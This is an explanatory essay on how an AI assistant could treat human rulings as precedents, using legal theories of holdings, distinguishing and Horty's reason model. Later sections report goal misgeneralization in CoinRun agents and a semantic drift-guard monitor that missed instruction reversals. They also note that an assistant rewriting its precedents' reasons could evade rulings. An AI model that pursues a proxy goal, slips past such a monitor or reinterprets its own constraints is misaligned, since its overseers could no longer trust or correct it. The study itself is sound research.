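A simpler method is to take the judge's own ruling as the holding, which is what lawyers usually do in practice. In *Legal Rules, Legal Reasoning, and Nonmonotonic Logic*, Rigoni (2014) gives the example of a past case holding that adult bookstores in residential neighborhoods are a nuisance. In the next dispute, a judge only has to check whether the shop is an adult bookstore in a residential neighborhood. If it is, the rule decides the case. Otherwise, the judge is free to decide it. A program could also apply such a rule if it could recognize an adult bookstore.

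*Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* examines four objections to finding the holding in the judge's own statement of the law. The judge may not have stated a rule, the stated rule may be too wide or too narrow, and different judges on an appeal court may state unrelated rules.

The ruling on the fall could run into any of these problems. "Because he asked" is a reason more than a rule. If the assistant treats it as the rule "stay silent whenever someone asks," it is much too broad, since the assistant would conceal a stroke. If the judge had written "stay silent about falls in the bathroom," the rule would not cover a fall in the hall. And a panel of three might have agreed on silence because one member cared about the man's autonomy, another thought the fall was trivial, and the third did not want to alarm his daughter. People can agree on a case without agreeing on a principle, which makes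 rulings easier to get but their scope harder to determine.

Courts do not treat the exact wording of a holding as binding, even when the earlier judge chose it carefully. They can also distinguish a precedent whose stated rule covers the new facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would be odd if precedents simply laid down rules, because England's Court of Appeal could not overrule the country's highest court but could narrow that court's rules whenever it found a suitable difference in the facts.

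In practice, a precedent constrains a judge only within its holding, and beyond that it is an analogy the judge can reject. Some philosophers argue instead that the binding part of a precedent is the principle that justifies it. Here the principle might be that competent adults control information about themselves, which would cover the phone scam as easily as the fall. But judges would then have to follow every good analogy with a past case, and they don't. An assistant also needs a boundary like the holding, so that it can tell what people have already decided from what it is inferring.

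### Reasons that were sufficient on the facts

The legal philosopher Grant Lamond offers an alternative that explains distinguishing. In *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (Lamond, 2005), he argues that a precedent is a decision made in a particular factual context, and that its holding identifies the features that gave sufficient reason for the result in that context. On this view, later courts must accept that the decision was correct on its facts but weigh the reasons again when the facts differ.

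On this view, the ruling establishes that a competent man's request was a good enough reason for the assistant to stay silent about his fall, despite the health risk, when nobody had asked it directly. His daughter has now phoned and asked directly, so the assistant can't treat the matter as settled. It also can't tell her merely because falls are dangerous, since the judge knew that and still ruled for silence. Legal theorists have developed a formal version of this idea, called the reason model.

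Lamond's account also explains why judges describe the facts at such length when only a few of them appear in the holding: the other facts are part of the context in which the reasons were sufficient. An AI's case base should therefore keep the full description of each case, including details that seemed unimportant. If the record of the first fall leaves out whether anyone had asked the assistant about it, nobody can tell later whether the daughter's question is new.

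However, Lamond expects the later court to assess the merits itself, without asking what the earlier court would have done. That is reasonable for a judge, who has legal authority, but an assistant that did the same would be making the value judgments that deferral is supposed to leave to people. Stone's objection also still applies to Lamond's account, because someone has to decide how generally to describe "he asked."

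Lamond's criticisms of the rival views also deserve some caution. He wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry too, so its objections to them come from a participant in the debate. McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, argues that Lamond misdescribes Joseph Raz's influential rule-based account in important ways. But a designer can accept Lamond's account of what a ruling establishes without letting the assistant do the later weighing. The assistant can treat the ruling as correct on its facts and send important differences back to a human judge.

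### What changes when the reader is a machine

A trial judge who misreads a precedent usually affects one dispute at first. The losing side can appeal, other judges may read the precedent differently, and a higher court can eventually correct the mistake. An AI may act on one reading thousands of times before anyone checks it. Suppose an assistant serves a million households, and someone in one of every thousand asks it each week to keep a medical secret. In a month, it would make about 4,000 decisions based on the same reading. If that reading is too broad, its mistakes will all be in the same direction.

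The people affected by too broad a reading may also never find out. If the assistant wrongly extends the ruling to the heart pills, the man's daughter won't know it is hiding anything, so she can't complain. If it wrongly tells her about them, her father will probably be angry and say so. Designers who rely on complaints will therefore hear more about readings that are too narrow, although those that are too broad may do more harm.

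### Ways to settle the scope

One way to settle the scope is to ask the judge, right after the ruling, whether the answer would be the same if the man had stopped taking his pills, or if he wanted to hide the fall from his son. If the four lists were independent, choosing among the 72 readings would take at most eight yes-or-no questions, one for each step up a list. They may not be independent, since a judge might let the man hide a financial loss from his daughter but not from his bank. Asking also takes the judge's time, and people may answer less carefully about imagined cases than about real ones, which is one reason courts give dicta less weight. A panel that agreed on the ruling may also disagree about its scope.

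The judge could instead write the scope into the ruling, so that nobody has to find the judge again. But a judge who writes a general boundary is writing a rule, and has the two handicaps that Hart described. A more modest record would state the question the judge answered, the full facts, the facts that mattered, and one nearby case on each side of the boundary. If this added five minutes to a ten-minute ruling, judging would take 50% longer. The boundary might also be wrong. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking judges to record the scope of their rulings and then, some weeks later, to decide real cases close to the boundary.

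The assistant could also keep several readings open. It would apply the ruling only when every reading that still fits covers the new case. Otherwise it would ask the judge whether the old ruling applies and remove the readings that conflict with the answer. All four readings in the first table cover a second fall, so the assistant would stay silent. The falls reading does not cover the heart pills, so the assistant would ask. If the judge said the old ruling applied, the assistant would remove the falls reading.

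This approach requires many questions early on, and it can fail if nobody listed the right reading. When one reading is a subset of another, as falls are a subset of medical facts, requiring every reading to agree has the same effect as using the narrower one, but keeping both lets the system identify which question to ask next.

Finally, the assistant could always take the narrowest reading. This limits the damage from extending a ruling too far and requires no more work from the judge. But each ruling would then settle few cases, and people in similar situations could be treated differently for no good reason. A narrow reading is also not necessarily cautious, because the assistant still has to decide what to do in cases the ruling does not cover. If its default is to inform the family, a narrow reading of the man's right to secrecy exposes more of his private life.

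Designers can combine these methods. The question and the full facts are worth recording every time, because they are easy to write down and hard to reconstruct later. The judge should focus on variations that are likely to arise often or cause serious harm. After the ruling on the fall, a good first question would be about the heart pills, since missed pills are common and staying silent about them could be fatal. Until the judge answers, the assistant should not assume that the ruling on the fall also covers missed pills.

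## When a past ruling binds and when it can be distinguished

Even when everyone agrees on what a ruling decided, someone still has to work out whether it settles the next case. The philosopher John Horty's reason model makes Lamond's account of precedent precise enough for a program to apply. He also described a simpler alternative, the result model, which ignores the judge's reasons.

### Factors, reasons, rules and cases

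Both models start from a list of factors. For the man who fell, S1 (he asked for secrecy) and S2 (he is competent to decide) favor staying silent. T1 (there is a health risk) and T2 (his daughter asks directly) favor telling her. An AI would also have to recognize these factors in an ordinary description, which is a separate problem.

Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, builds the other definitions from factors:

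- A fact situation, $X$, is the set of factors present in a dispute.
- A reason is a set of factors that all favor the same side. It holds in $X$ if $X$ contains all of them. Adding a factor to a reason never makes it weaker.
- A rule, $R \rightarrow s$, means that reason $R$ supports outcome $s$, although opposing reasons may outweigh it.
- A case, $\langle X,\, R \rightarrow s,\, s\rangle$, combines the facts, the rule the judge relied on and the outcome.

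The judge's ruling on the fall was "stay silent, because he asked," which becomes

$$c_1 = \langle \{S1, S2, T1\},\; \{S1\} \rightarrow \text{silent},\; \text{silent} \rangle$$

The man's competence is among the facts but not in the reason, because the judge did not mention it.

### The result model

In the result model, a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. Let $X^s$ be the factors in $X$ that favor the winning side, and $X^{\bar s}$ those that favor the other side. A precedent with facts $X$ and outcome $s$ requires the same outcome in a new situation $Y$ if

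$$X^s \subseteq Y^s \quad\text{and}\quad Y^{\bar s} \subseteq X^{\bar s}$$

For a past ruling to bind, the new case must have every factor that supported the old outcome and no opposing factor that the old case lacked. For example, if a competent man's request justified silence about a fall that put his health at risk, such a request also justifies silence about a fall that didn't.

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, follows Horty in connecting the reason model with Arthur Goodhart's theory. In both, the judge's stated reasons have no binding force of their own.

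### The reason model

In Horty's reason model, each ruling ranks the judge's stated reason above every opposing reason that was present. If $U$ is a reason for the losing side and $V$ a reason for the winning side, case $c$ ranks $U$ below $V$ under this condition:

$$U <_c V \quad\text{if and only if}\quad U \subseteq X \ \text{ and }\ R \subseteq V$$

The ruling on the fall therefore ranks {T1} below {S1}. It also ranks {T1} below {S1, S2}, because a second factor for silence can't weaken the case for silence. We can't infer from it how S2 alone compares with T1.

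Any new decision produces a ranking too, and the model allows the decision only if this ranking doesn't contradict the existing ones. Two rankings contradict each other if one puts $U$ below $V$ and the other puts $V$ below $U$. (Canavotto extends the model to case bases that already contain contradictions, by forbidding only new ones.)

The table applies both models to four new cases, with the ruling on the fall as the only precedent.

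| New case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| {S1, S2, T1}: another competent man falls and asks for secrecy | silent | silent |
| {S1, S2, T1, T2}: the daughter phones and asks | open | open, but a decision to tell her must rely on T2 |
| {S1, T1}: a man asks for secrecy, but his competence is not among the factors | open | silent |
| {S2, T1}: a competent man falls and asks for nothing | open | open |

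When the daughter phones, the new judge can't cite the health risk alone as the reason to tell her, because that would rank {S1, S2} below {T1}, and the ruling on the fall ranked {S1, S2} above {T1}. The new judge can cite the health risk together with the fact that she asked, which would rank {S1, S2} below {T1, T2}. The earlier judge never made that comparison, because nobody had asked, so the new judge can also choose silence.

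The two models give different results for {S1, T1}. In the result model, the precedent doesn't bind because the new case lacks S2, which supported the old outcome. In the reason model, the precedent binds even without S2, because the judge ranked the request alone above the health risk and the new case contains nothing else in favor of telling.

More generally, the reason model requires outcome $s$ in $Y$ whenever some precedent for $s$ satisfies

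$$R \subseteq Y^s \quad\text{and}\quad Y^{\bar s} \subseteq X^{\bar s}$$

The reason model's test is the same as the result model's, except that $R$ replaces $X^s$. A stated reason often includes only some of the factors on the winning side, so precedents bind more often in the reason model. A ruling binds in fewer later cases when the judge includes more factors in the reason.

A program can check a proposed decision against precedent quickly because, as Canavotto explains, it only has to compare the stated reasons in decided cases. Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would be impractical with many factors, because each added factor doubles the number of pairs. If the case base contains no contradictions, the program needs at most one comparison for each precedent that went the other way. Canavotto also proves that precedents always leave a judge at least one permitted decision.

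Neither model determines how a judge should rule when precedent allows either outcome. A court would then decide the case on its merits, while an assistant that defers to humans would send it to a human judge.

### Distinguishing, extending and overruling

If the assistant sends the daughter's call to a human judge, the judge could distinguish the ruling on the fall, extend it or overrule it, and each choice would change the ranking differently.

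| Choice | Decision about the call | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish | tell her, because of {T1, T2} | adds {S1, S2} below {T1, T2} |
| Extend | stay silent, because of {S1} | adds {T1, T2} below {S1} |
| Overrule | tell her, because of {T1} | removes {T1} below {S1}, adds {S1, S2} below {T1} |

A judge who distinguishes or extends a precedent keeps its ranking and adds to it. If the judge distinguishes the ruling on the fall, that ruling still requires silence when another competent man falls and nobody asks. Overruling a case removes it from the case base, along with everything it contributed to the ranking.

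The judge's choice of reason also affects later cases. If the judge says "tell her, because she asked," the reason is {T2} alone. The assistant would then have to answer her next question, even about something harmless, such as what her father spent on lottery tickets. If the reason were {T1, T2}, the ruling would not decide whether the assistant had to answer that question.

Mullins traces the difference between distinguishing and overruling to the limits of a judge's authority. A judge has the power to decide only on the facts presented, so a later judge who distinguishes the ruling, by finding a new reason in new facts, doesn't override the earlier judge. Overruling does override the earlier judge. A designer could therefore let any human judge distinguish a ruling but require a larger panel to overrule one.

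Some legal theorists think this distinction is an illusion, because a precedent lays down a rule and a judge who departs from the rule has changed it, whatever the judge calls the change. Joseph Raz suggested that a later court may only narrow the old rule, and that the narrower rule must still give the original result in the original case. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin reply that such limits don't constrain anyone, because a judge whose new rule fails them can always write an equivalent rule that passes (reported in Rigoni 2014, *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*).

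Rigoni answers that strict rule-based theories leave out the practice of distinguishing, while theories like Horty's and Lamond's explain it. The reason model also withstands Alexander and Sherwin's objection better, because it constrains how judges rank reasons, however they word their rules. To rule in favor of telling the daughter without overruling anything, the judge needs a factor for telling her that was absent from the first case. A judge could still cite a new fact without believing it matters, but Rigoni sets this kind of insincerity aside. An AI with a fixed list of factors would have less room to invent such excuses, but it would also miss any real reason not on the list.

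### When a factor is missing

The reason model's answer for {S1, T1} may be dangerous. If a new medicine has left the man badly confused when he falls and asks for secrecy, S2 is missing, but the ruling on the fall still requires the assistant to say nothing. The judge almost certainly did not intend this. The man in the original case was competent, so the judge had no reason to consider someone who wasn't.

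One solution is to list incompetence as a separate factor for telling, T3. The new case becomes {S1, T1, T3}. Because T3 favors telling and was absent from the original case, a judge can distinguish the ruling.

Mullins gives two reasons for caution about automatically treating every missing factor as a factor for the other side. First, a factor may be missing only because nobody has the information. If the assistant doesn't know whether the man is confused, it shouldn't conclude that he is. Second, the absence of a reason for one side often doesn't help the other. In a trade secret dispute, bribing a rival's employee to get the secret counts against a company, but not having bribed anyone doesn't count in its favor.

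If every missing factor counted for the other side, a judge could distinguish any precedent whose winning side had a factor that the new case lacked. The precedent would bind only when all of the winning side's factors were present again, which is the result model's test. It is better to add opposing factors one at a time, only where the absence matters, and to record "unknown" separately from "no."

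An assistant could also use both models together. When both require silence, it stays silent. When only the reason model requires silence, some factor that supported the old outcome is missing, and the assistant asks a human judge whether that matters. It would then ask about the confused man even if nobody had thought of T3, though it would also ask more questions overall. It would still miss a danger that isn't on the list. If no factor covers a blow to the head, both models give the same result for a man who hit his head as for one who didn't.

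### A robot childminder

Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit want to use the reason model to give machines ethical knowledge, and they suggest a robot childminder as one application. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) reports that Canavotto presented the idea at a seminar in April 2023. She presented it again that November in a talk called *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*. The machine's body of norms would grow as the common law does, which she describes as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances."

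Nobody would have to write a complete guide to looking after children before the robot started work. Suppose a father rules that his daughter may skip her nap because a friend is visiting, even though she is tired. The next time a friend visits, tiredness alone would not justify insisting on a nap. If she also had a fever, her mother could distinguish the ruling and send her to bed. The robot would then have a ranking of reasons from both parents, although they had never discussed naps in general. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* similarly describes courts as gradually producing a priority ordering of reasons for a whole society.

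The childminder is only a possible application, so it illustrates the model without testing it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes a more detailed design, in which a reinforcement-learning agent has a separate ethics module. The module uses learned reasons to infer what the agent ought to do, and is meant to keep its behavior in line with those obligations. A more common approach is to build ethics into the reward by giving outcomes numerical values, so that only consequences count. The paper's design builds on Horty's account of how reasons support moral decisions, not on his model of precedent, so it doesn't show whether an agent could follow a growing body of rulings.

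### Too many possible situations

A judge needs only one new factor for the other side to distinguish a precedent, and there usually is one. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) uses CATO, a program for arguing about American trade-secret cases, to illustrate the problem. CATO has 13 factors for each side, and each of the 26 can be present or absent, which gives $2^{26}$ possible situations, or about 67 million.

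Suppose that a precedent has three factors for the winner and three for the loser. In the result model, it binds only if a new case has all three of the winner's factors and none of the ten other factors that could have helped the loser. The number of situations that qualify is

$$2^{10} \times 2^{3} = 8{,}192$$

In the reason model, if the judge gave a single factor as the reason, the precedent binds in $2^{12} \times 2^{3} = 32{,}768$ situations. This is four times as many, but still only about one in 2,000. The calculation exaggerates the problem, because real disputes tend to resemble each other and some combinations of factors can't occur. Bench-Capon likewise concludes that the reason model helps but is far from a complete solution.

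His solution is to divide each case into issues. To win a trade-secret case, a plaintiff has to show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. The first depends on whether the information was valuable and whether the plaintiff kept it secret. Each precedent then counts separately on each issue it decided.

In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), a court held that the recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade could be a trade secret even though others could easily duplicate it. The defendant had learned the recipe in confidence. A later defendant might instead bribe an employee to get a recipe that is just as easy to copy. If we compare the two cases as wholes, a lawyer could use the bribe to distinguish *Mason*. But bribery has nothing to do with whether a recipe is valuable, so *Mason* still counts as precedent on that issue.

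In Bench-Capon's scheme, no question depends on more than five others, so settling any one question takes at most $2^5 = 32$ precedents. He calculates that fewer than 150 would settle all the questions, even in the result model. Collecting that many is realistic, since an earlier program for predicting trade-secret decisions used more than 180 cases.

However, those 150 precedents would have to cover the right combinations of factors. Cases that arrive by chance would repeat the common combinations many times before they covered the rare ones. Designers of a case base for an AI could avoid some of this delay by asking human judges to rule on hypothetical cases with the missing combinations.

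Someone also has to identify the issues. Bench-Capon could take most of his from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, but no comparable text covers what a home assistant should tell a man's family. Dividing a case into the wrong issues would also cause mistakes. Suppose designers make the assistant first decide whether the man's request is valid, and then whether silence would endanger him. A mildly confused man's request might be a good enough reason to hide a bruise but not a broken hip, and the assistant can't represent that difference with a single yes or no about validity. Bench-Capon accepts that some questions may require weighing factors directly, particularly when there are few precedents.

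### Factors that come in degrees

In CATO, each factor is either present or absent, but many things that matter to courts come in degrees. Bench-Capon points out that the *Restatement* lists the extent of a company's security measures and the amount of effort or money it spent developing its information as considerations. Competence and health risk also come in degrees.

The reason model has a problem when factors vary by degree. Suppose the assistant scores competence from 0 to 10. The man in the original ruling scored 9, and another man who falls scores 8. "His competence is 8 or lower" is a reason, if a weak one, for telling his daughter. It was not true of the first man, so a judge can use it to distinguish the ruling. A judge could use a slightly higher health risk in the same way. The ruling therefore binds only when the new case is at least as strong for silence on every scale, so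 the reason model collapses into the result model. Horty found this collapse himself and later proposed a modification to avoid it. According to Mullins, Horty and Gabriel Broughton have shown that other plausible extensions of the model collapse in similar ways.

A simpler remedy is to divide each scale into a few bands, as CATO does with security measures. Adequate measures are a factor for the plaintiff, a lack of measures is a factor for the defendant, and anything in between counts for neither. An assistant could use S2 for people who are clearly competent, T3 for people who clearly are not, and neither factor for those in between. Scores of 8 and 9 would then fall in the same band and be treated the same.

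Bands also allow a more serious version of a factor to rank differently. In Bench-Capon's scheme, a company's security measures can outweigh its telling some outsiders a secret, but not its making the secret public. The assistant's designers could likewise split T1 into minor and grave health risks. If the man had only bruised himself, the ruling on the fall would then rank his request above a minor risk, and another judge would have to decide how it ranks against a grave one.

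But people still have to choose where each band begins, which is a value judgment. Two men on either side of a boundary could be treated differently despite having almost the same condition, so cases near a boundary would be good ones to send to human judges.

### Reinterpreting the stated reason

In the reason model, the judge's stated reason is fixed, but real courts sometimes change it later. When a later court narrows a precedent by adding facts from the old case to the stated reason, Mullins calls this "restrictive reinterpretation". His example is the English doctrine of common employment, which protected employers from liability when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading earlier precedents as limited to employees engaged in the same activity.

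A judge could narrow the ruling on the fall by reading "because he asked" as "because he asked and was competent." The reason then changes from {S1} to {S1, S2}, so the ruling no longer requires silence in the case {S1, T1}.

The reason model is at risk because courts could do the same to every precedent. If they expand each reason until it includes all the factors on the winning side, then $R = X^s$ in every case and the two models give the same answers. Judges' written reasons would then impose no constraint of their own, as the American legal realist Karl Llewellyn suspected. He observed that a later court could narrow a case until it covered only its particular facts.

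Mullins defends the model in part by classifying restrictive reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling. The later court can't change the old facts or outcome, and it can add only factors that were present in the old case. Even the narrowest reading of the ruling on the fall ranks {T1} below {S1, S2}. But the reinterpretation removes part of the original ranking, since {T1} no longer ranks below {S1} alone. Mullins therefore sees good reason to limit the practice to courts that also have the power to overrule, which would confine the collapse to the top of the legal system.

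Mullins also argues that later cases make a reason harder to narrow. Suppose another judge rules for silence in {S1, S3, T1}, where S3 means that a doctor has already examined the man, and again gives "because he asked" as the reason. Mullins considers requiring courts to reinterpret related cases together, meaning cases that share a stated reason and at least one opposing factor. These two rulings are related in this sense, so a judge who wanted to add competence (S2) to the reason for the first would also have to add it to the reason for the second. The requirement would block that change because S2 is not among the second ruling's facts.

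Mullins is inclined to treat this as a matter of coherence more than a strict rule. A judge who narrowed only the inconvenient ruling would stay within the formal limits but would have trouble justifying it. The need for justification is weak protection if the decision-maker is a program, which may not have to justify itself to anyone. If an assistant could rewrite the reasons behind its precedents, it could escape any ruling unless the new case was at least as strong as the old one on every factor. Designers should therefore reserve reinterpretation for human judges who also have the power to overrule.

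Those judges will sometimes need to narrow the reason given in an earlier ruling. The judge who wrote "because he asked" probably assumed the man was competent, and the mistake may become apparent only when a confused man makes the same request. Overruling the decision would remove the protection for competent people too. Narrowing the reason to {S1, S2} would keep that protection without requiring the assistant to hide the confused man's fall.

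## How a learned model decides that two cases are alike

The reason model needs a list of factors before it can compare two cases. A learned generalizer starts from a description in ordinary words, so it has to identify the features of a case and determine which of them matter.

### Likeness needs a standard of relevance

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that calling two things similar means very little unless we specify in what respect. A pilot comparing suitcases at an airport cares about their weight, while a passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going, so the two may group the same suitcases differently.

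Counting shared properties doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a property is simply the set of things that have it. Among $n$ things, the number of sets that contain any given two is

$$2^{\,n-2}$$

because each of the other $n-2$ things can be either in the set or out of it. In a case base of ten cases, any two share 256 properties, whichever two we pick. By this count, the elderly man's fall is as much like his next fall as it is like a burnt dinner. Some properties have to count for more than others, and the count can't tell us which.

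Lawyers settle whether two cases are alike by arguing about it. Araszkiewicz (2024), in *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation*, lists questions that lawyers use to challenge an appeal to an earlier case, such as whether the shared feature is relevant, how the cases differ, and whether some other case shares more with the new one but doesn't support the same conclusion. In the reason model, people decide what is relevant in advance by choosing the factors. The features that a learned model treats as relevant depend on its training, and its designers may never have seen what they are.

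### From words to distances

The embedding of a case description is a vector, usually of several hundred numbers. To measure how close a new case's embedding, $u$, is to a stored case's, $v$, a program typically calculates their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

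For illustration, imagine vectors with only three numbers, which measure how much a description is about medical matters, family and confusion.

| Case | Vector | Cosine with the first fall |
|---|---|---|
| A competent man falls and asks for secrecy | (3, 3, 0) | 1.00 |
| The same, but he is badly confused | (3, 3, 1) | 0.97 |
| A competent woman faints and asks for secrecy, in a description mostly about her family | (1, 3, 0) | 0.89 |

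The confused man's case is closer to the original than the woman's is, even though his probably needs the opposite ruling and hers probably needs the same one. The numbers in a real embedding have no such labels, and nobody chose what they measure. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the similarity between embeddings mostly reflects topic and leaves out other parts of meaning, such as negation.

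### Close cases that need opposite rulings

Real sentences behave in much the same way. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two nearly identical sentences about research grants, whose cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, explains why this happens so often. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In his test material, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original, and a faithful restatement about 6%. A score that mainly tracks wording will therefore rate the reversal as closer to the original.

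Frias also audited a "drift guard," software that is supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same thing. The alarm was triggered by a cosine similarity below 0.60 between the original and the rewrite. Frias tested 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and the guard caught none of them, because the lowest score was 0.83. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.96. The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites.

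Embeddings do carry some information about meaning. Frias built a second test in which reversals and faithful restatements shared equally many words with the original. He measured how often a model scored a faithful restatement above a reversal, where guessing would give 0.5. Nine model configurations scored between 0.44 and 0.82. The best two scored 0.79 to 0.90 when full reversals were compared directly with paraphrases. These numbers are rough because each task had only ten pairs of each kind.

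The selection step in Chen and Zhang's method can reject a wrongly retrieved precedent, such as the competent man's case when the new man is confused. But it can't recover the right precedent if the search missed it because it was worded differently. Designers can reduce this risk by retrieving many cases, or by having a model rewrite every description in a standard form before embedding it.

### Features that always occur together

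A model can also learn the wrong feature from rulings that are all correct. Suppose human judges have ruled on 200 cases in which a man fell. In half of them, a competent man asked for secrecy, and the judges ruled that the AI should stay silent. In the rest, a confused man asked for nothing, and the judges ruled that the AI should tell his family. These rulings fit "stay silent if he asks" and "stay silent if he is competent" equally well. Another 10,000 rulings of the same two kinds would not distinguish between them. We would find out which rule the model had learned only when a confused man asked for secrecy.

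Goal misgeneralization is the name for this failure in trained agents: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the condition that makes it possible. Training on a set of situations $\mathcal{S}$ is ambiguous between two objectives, $U$ and $\tilde U$, if

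$$\Pi^*_\sigma(U) = \Pi^*_\sigma(\tilde U) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

where $\Pi^*_\sigma$ is the set of best policies in situation $\sigma$. If the objectives call for different behavior elsewhere, the agent may follow the wrong one there.

The classic experiment uses CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still navigated well, but they tended to run to the end of the level and miss the coin. The reward was correct throughout, but in training "get the coin" and "go right" always led to the same behavior.

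The failure also became rarer when the researchers put the coin in a random place more often during training. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents needed surprisingly little variety. Those trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared.

An agent that only runs to the right will still pick up any coin in its path, so its success rate can hide the fact that it isn't seeking the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), the baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time. Similarly, a model that had learned to check only for a request would give the right answer whenever the person asking was competent.

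A language model has an advantage over a CoinRun agent because it has been trained on a great deal of text about competence and consent before it is given any rulings. It may therefore correctly treat competence as relevant, but it would be relying on that earlier training, since the judges have not yet decided the question.

### Can language models distinguish precedents?

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested six language models on American trade-secret law. In each problem, they gave the model two cases, each written as a list of four factors from CATO. For the harder tasks, the model also received a diagram of the legal concerns those factors support. Each task had 253 problems.

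| Task | Five reasoning models | Qwen3 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List every distinction between the cases | 100% | 100% |
| Say whether a given distinction can be emphasized or downplayed | 65–92% | 30% |
| Find all the significant distinctions | 11–34% | 0% |

A distinction is significant in this test if it weakens the argument and no other fact makes up for it. Suppose the company in the precedent won after taking security measures, and the company in the new case took none. The missing measures could matter less if the rival in the new case had signed a nondisclosure agreement, because that might be enough to show an effort to keep the secret.

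These models found every difference but often could not tell which differences mattered, which is the problem Goodman described. The last task was hard partly because an answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right distinctions. A program worked out the right answers from formal rules, so the test measures how well models apply a complicated procedure more than how well they judge like lawyers. Models have also improved since 2025, and the strongest ones today could score much higher.

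The test also did not involve finding factors in a story. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for signs of that ability inside three small open models. They used language models to write and label nearly 8,000 short passages, most of which expressed one of CATO's 26 factors. People checked 220 of the labels and agreed with 217. Zhang and Ashley then trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from the models' internal activity, and the classifiers separated the passages almost perfectly.

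However, a classifier that only looked at words and pairs of adjacent words did nearly as well, so the models might understand the factors or might just represent the vocabulary that goes with them. In the smallest model, the same single internal feature was best for detecting both that a product *could* be reverse-engineered and that the defendant *had* reverse-engineered it, although a court may need to treat those facts differently.

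Agreement with past outcomes is a poor substitute for such tests. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested models in three settings on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Always answering "violation" would have been right 77% of the time, and the best setting got only one more case right. But human annotators found marked differences in the quality of reasoning between the settings, which a designer who looked only at agreement with the court would have missed.

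### Do moral judgments survive rewording?

A learned model should give the same answer when only the wording of a case changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 personal conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault, then asked again after changing how the story was told or how the question was asked.

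| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence added, altered or removed | 7.5% |
| A sentence added to influence the verdict | 10.8% |
| The story told from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| The explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions moved to the system prompt, which comes before the user's message | 22.5% |

Depending on the model, 4% to 13% of verdicts changed even when the researchers repeated exactly the same question, so the trivial edits had little or no effect of their own. Changing the viewpoint clearly had an effect, though some of it may have come from the retold stories dropping the community's usual vocabulary. The last two rows come from a smaller sample of 100 stories.

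In one story, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most often, 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person.

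Longer reasoning did not remove the problem, as four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a similar test. Newer models seem to have some of the same weakness. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, tried two rewordings of each dilemma in a sample. A model's most common answer stayed the same across all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of dilemmas. But the answers were points on a scale, so even a small shift counted as a change. The models' ranking of the dilemmas stayed nearly the same.

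*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) finds that unpleasant but irrelevant details generally make models less likely to choose helpful behavior, while pleasant ones make them more likely to. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that the order and wording of scenarios also change human moral judgments, and that researchers have not settled whether these effects are stronger in models or in people.

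A model can also fail by *not* changing its answer when a small change in wording changes the meaning of a case. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made such changes to 30 moral scenarios. In one, they changed the reason a person cuts off an elder's beard from "to shame him" to "to shave him." On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4, the average human rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.9 to −3.8. Over all the scenarios, human ratings moved by an average of 2.2 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4. Llama-3.1 70B, a larger open model, did better at 1.2. These models are old, so the gap may be smaller now, but a designer should test for both kinds of error, because an assistant that doesn't respond to these changes might also not respond to the word "confused."

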